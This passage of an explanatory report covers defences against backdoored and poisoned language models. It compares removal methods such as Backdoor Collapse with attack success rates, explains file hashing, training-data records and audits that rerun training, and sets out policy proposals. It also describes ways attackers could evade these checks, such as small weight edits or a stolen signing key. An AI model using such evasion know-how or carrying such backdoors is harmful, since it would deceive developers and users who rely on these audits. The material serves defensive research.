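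Reese and colleagues also describe a blunter approach called SEAM. The defender retrains the model on randomly labelled data until it forgets both its task and the backdoor, then teaches it the task again with a small set of correct examples. This worked well for image and text classifiers, but a general-purpose language model has far more to relearn, and a small set of examples could hardly restore it all.

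Ordinary safety training often leaves a backdoor in place. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tries to remove it by first adding more backdoors. The defender trains the suspect model to give a fixed, harmless reply to two triggers the defender has chosen. The researchers found that the attacker's unknown trigger then tends to produce the same reply, as if the new backdoors had overwritten the old one. An extra term in the training loss strengthens this effect by pulling the last-layer activations for the defender's two triggers together. The defender then fine-tunes the model to answer normally when the chosen triggers appear, and the attacker's trigger usually loses its effect as well.

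The table shows the average attack success rate for word, sentence and paragraph triggers. Of the rival methods, Fine-Mixing did best on average.

| Treatment | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 41.5% | 90.3% | 89.6% |
| Fine-Mixing | 18.7% | 27.5% | 9.4% |
| Adding and removing known backdoors | 5.9% | 2.9% | 4.4% |

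The overall average was 4.4%, and accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed. The method also worked on backdoors planted by editing weights or by corrupting the feedback used in reinforcement learning, leaving success rates of at most 8.25%. In another test, the bad behaviour came only after the model had begun its answer with a refusal. The method reduced the success rate to zero, but with 26 test prompts, a true rate of up to about 11% could plausibly give that result.

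A rate of 4.4% may still be enough for a patient attacker. If each use of the trigger had an independent 4.4% chance of working, an attacker who used it 32 times would have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. The defender also needs the weights and some clean training data. The main tests used backdoors in a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, which is very different from an agent that plans on somebody's behalf. It would be useful to know whether the backdoors return with further training, as they did in the models that learned to talk like pirates.

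Removal is much easier if the defender has already found the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) proposes that the repaired model should answer a prompt containing the trigger as the original would have answered it without the trigger, and should answer all other prompts as before. The paper's method edits the weights directly and assumes that the defender knows both the trigger and how the attacker inserts it.

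*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers a newer type of model, which fills in hidden parts of a text instead of always writing from left to right. The researchers recovered the trigger with their own scanner, then retrained a small set of added weights on 512 ordinary prompts. They used the model's own outputs as a guide, so they needed neither a reference model nor correct answers. Across 12 groups of tests, the average attack success rate fell from 95% to 1%, while a quality score for ordinary answers went from 3.57 to 3.56. But the method requires the trigger, so it doesn't help a defender whose scanner finds none.

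### What a hash and a signature prove

Since cleaning is unreliable for large models, a developer has good reason to prevent tampering. The simplest tools protect the finished file. A *cryptographic hash* is a short fingerprint computed from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with a given hash. A signature links the hash to a publisher.

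1. The publisher computes the hash of the finished model file.
2. The publisher signs the hash with a secret key and releases the signature along with the file.
3. The user computes the hash of the file they received.
4. The user checks the signature against this hash, using the publisher's public key.

If a model file passes a digital signature check, it is identical to one that somebody signed with the secret key. The check would therefore detect changes an attacker made to the file on a download site. But it doesn't show that the model was clean when it was signed. The check would still succeed if the publisher had unknowingly trained on poisoned data, or if somebody had signed a tampered model with a stolen key.

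A customer who reaches a model through an online service has no file to check. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want companies to regularly compare the models they are running with approved hashes, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel, so that an intruder who controls the software can't fake the result. They also want more than one person to approve each release, and a log of who approved it and what testing took place. The system prompt needs the same protection, because a check of the weights alone would have missed the change somebody made to Grok's instructions in May 2025.

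### Records of data, and limits on insiders

A developer can also compute the hash of each training dataset when it arrives and check it again before training, which would expose any change made in between. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping the data on storage that nobody can overwrite, with copies in several places, and logging every filter or edit. The record should include the address and collection time of each web page. It should also identify the model that produced any AI-generated data, to guard against subliminal learning.

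Such records also let investigators search the exact data a model learned from if it later behaves oddly. Banerjee and Aarne think it may be easier to find the examples behind a known bad behaviour than to catch all the poison in advance. They calculate that an attacker who controlled 0.00029% of a collection of 100 trillion tokens could defeat even a filter that removed 99.9% of the poison, if a near-constant number of poisoned documents is enough to tamper with a model at that scale.

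Developers could limit what any one insider can change or know. Nobody should be able to change a dataset or a filter alone, and staff who work on one filter should not know how the others work. Developers can also plant examples that a working filter should catch, to find out whether somebody has replaced it with a weaker one. However, splitting up knowledge of the filters slows the work and may lead to worse ones. It also gives more power to the few people who understand the whole system, and one of them could be the attacker.

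### Checking that the recorded training produced the weights

A record of the training data is of little use if somebody trained on data missing from it or edited the weights afterwards. To rule this out, a developer has to show that the recorded data and code produced the released weights.

Hashes alone can't detect tampering during training, because the weights change at every step and there is no approved version to compare them with. An auditor has to repeat parts of the training. Banerjee and Aarne list what the developer might need to save at each step, including the weights before and after, the batch of data, the settings and the *random seeds* (the starting values used to generate random numbers). The auditor could then load one set of saved weights, rerun the recorded steps, and check whether the result matches the next saved set.

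Storage is likely to be a major bottleneck for auditors who check training by repeating parts of it from saved copies of the model. As a rough example, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so saving it after each of 100,000 steps would take 200 petabytes for the weights alone. Saving every hundredth step reduces this to two petabytes, but the auditor has to repeat 100 steps to check each of the 1,000 stretches between saves. Repeating 50 stretches at random takes 5% of the original training computation. It has a 5% chance of catching an attacker who interfered in only one stretch, and about a 95% chance if the attacker interfered in 60.

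Training the same model twice on the same data rarely gives identical weights, partly because large groups of chips add numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding. The auditor therefore has to tolerate some difference, and a careful attacker might keep a change small enough to pass. Banerjee and Aarne consider exactly repeatable training a promising direction, but say it needs more research.

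Perfect verification of training would limit an attacker's options, though it would not prove that the data was clean. It would prevent direct edits to the weights and, if the attacker couldn't influence the random seeds, the use of false random numbers. The known cryptographic backdoors depend on one of these two methods. The attacker could then only poison the data, and Kaneko's theorem would apply as long as the poison worked only through its labels.

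### Proposals and adoption

Banerjee and Aarne group the defences into four approaches: securing the systems that train and run models, auditing the data, auditing the finished model, and monitoring and restricting the model while it is in use, in case the other three have failed. They describe all four as significantly underdeveloped and don't think any one of them is enough. A customer can also buy models from several developers and use them to check one another, so that one compromised developer does less harm.

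They direct four recommendations at the US government.

- **Test attacks.** Intelligence agencies would try to break into AI companies' systems, and security firms would separately try to poison models on copies of the training setup. One or two companies would volunteer in the first year. By the third year, participation could be compulsory for companies with large federal contracts.
- **Voluntary standards.** NIST would write standards at three levels. The lowest would protect against teams of about ten professionals with up to $1 million, and the highest against states that can spend close to $1 billion and assign 1,000 people for several years.
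- **An information-sharing centre.** AI developers, data-centre operators and security agencies would exchange warnings, with legal protection so that companies could discuss poisoning attacks without breaching competition law.
- **Research programmes.** Government research agencies would hire three programme managers, for detecting subversion, securing infrastructure and controlling untrusted models.

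The test attacks would be most informative about fine-tuning. Banerjee and Aarne are unsure how to test poisoning of pre-training data, because later training might remove the behaviour, and if it didn't, the company might have to restart an extremely expensive training run. That is one reason to use copies, though they aren't confident that copies are realistic enough.

Forethought proposes a research contest that could show which of these measures are worth the cost to companies. One team builds the best affordable defence and then stops changing it. A second team attacks it, getting more and more access until it succeeds. The defenders then improve their methods against that attack, and get an additional security measure, such as a full record of the training data, only if they still can't stop it.

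Several of Forethought's questions concern a defender who acts after the attacker. One proposal is to train in ten passwords for bad behaviour, train them all out again, and see whether an unknown eleventh disappears too. *Backdoor Collapse* gives some evidence that this can work for simple backdoors, but not for a password that activates a secret loyalty. Another proposal is to train in a master password that overrides the others and include it in every conversation, which would suppress the backdoor without removing it. Forethought would put about 55% of additional research effort into the case where a company protects and audits its models but doesn't track all its training data, and 40% into the case where it also tracks all the data.

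Public evidence of adoption is thin. Forethought guessed in January 2026 that frontier companies audited their models but could not reliably stop somebody from swapping them, and Banerjee and Aarne say that many of these measures create extra work, which keeps the industry from adopting them. Some companies share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but the government doesn't take part. The White House's AI Action Plan calls for an information-sharing centre for critical industries that use AI, but not for the companies that develop it. The SL5 Task Force is developing standards to protect weights from the most capable states. Simpler checks are further along, such as malware scans, signed files and the test for tampered adapters that CrowdStrike presented in November 2026. None of these gives a customer a verified history of a frontier model's training.

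### Who keeps the records?

Provenance requires the customer to trust whoever recorded how the developer trained the model, instead of trusting the model itself. If the developer alone controls the log, a dishonest developer can falsify it. This is much harder if the developer has to commit to the log in advance. A company that publishes the hash of its training data before training begins can keep the data private, but can't later show an auditor a cleaner version. The attacker then has to corrupt the record when it is made, before anyone knows which parts an auditor will check.

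Spreading the records among several parties helps for the same reason. If three record-keepers each had an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that all three were corrupt would be one in a thousand. But three employees who answer to the same executive are not independent, and senior executives are among the attackers Banerjee worries about most. So at least one record-keeper has to be outside the company, which means giving an outsider access to some of the company's most valuable secrets.

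Users of openly published models seldom get any records, and the publisher may release only the weights. If one user finds a backdoor in a file, others can still use the file's hash to check at once whether they have the same one. Otherwise, users can choose publishers who disclose more, or treat the model as possibly tampered with. In that case, they can apply a removal method, which may not work completely, and give the model no more access to their files and accounts than its job requires.
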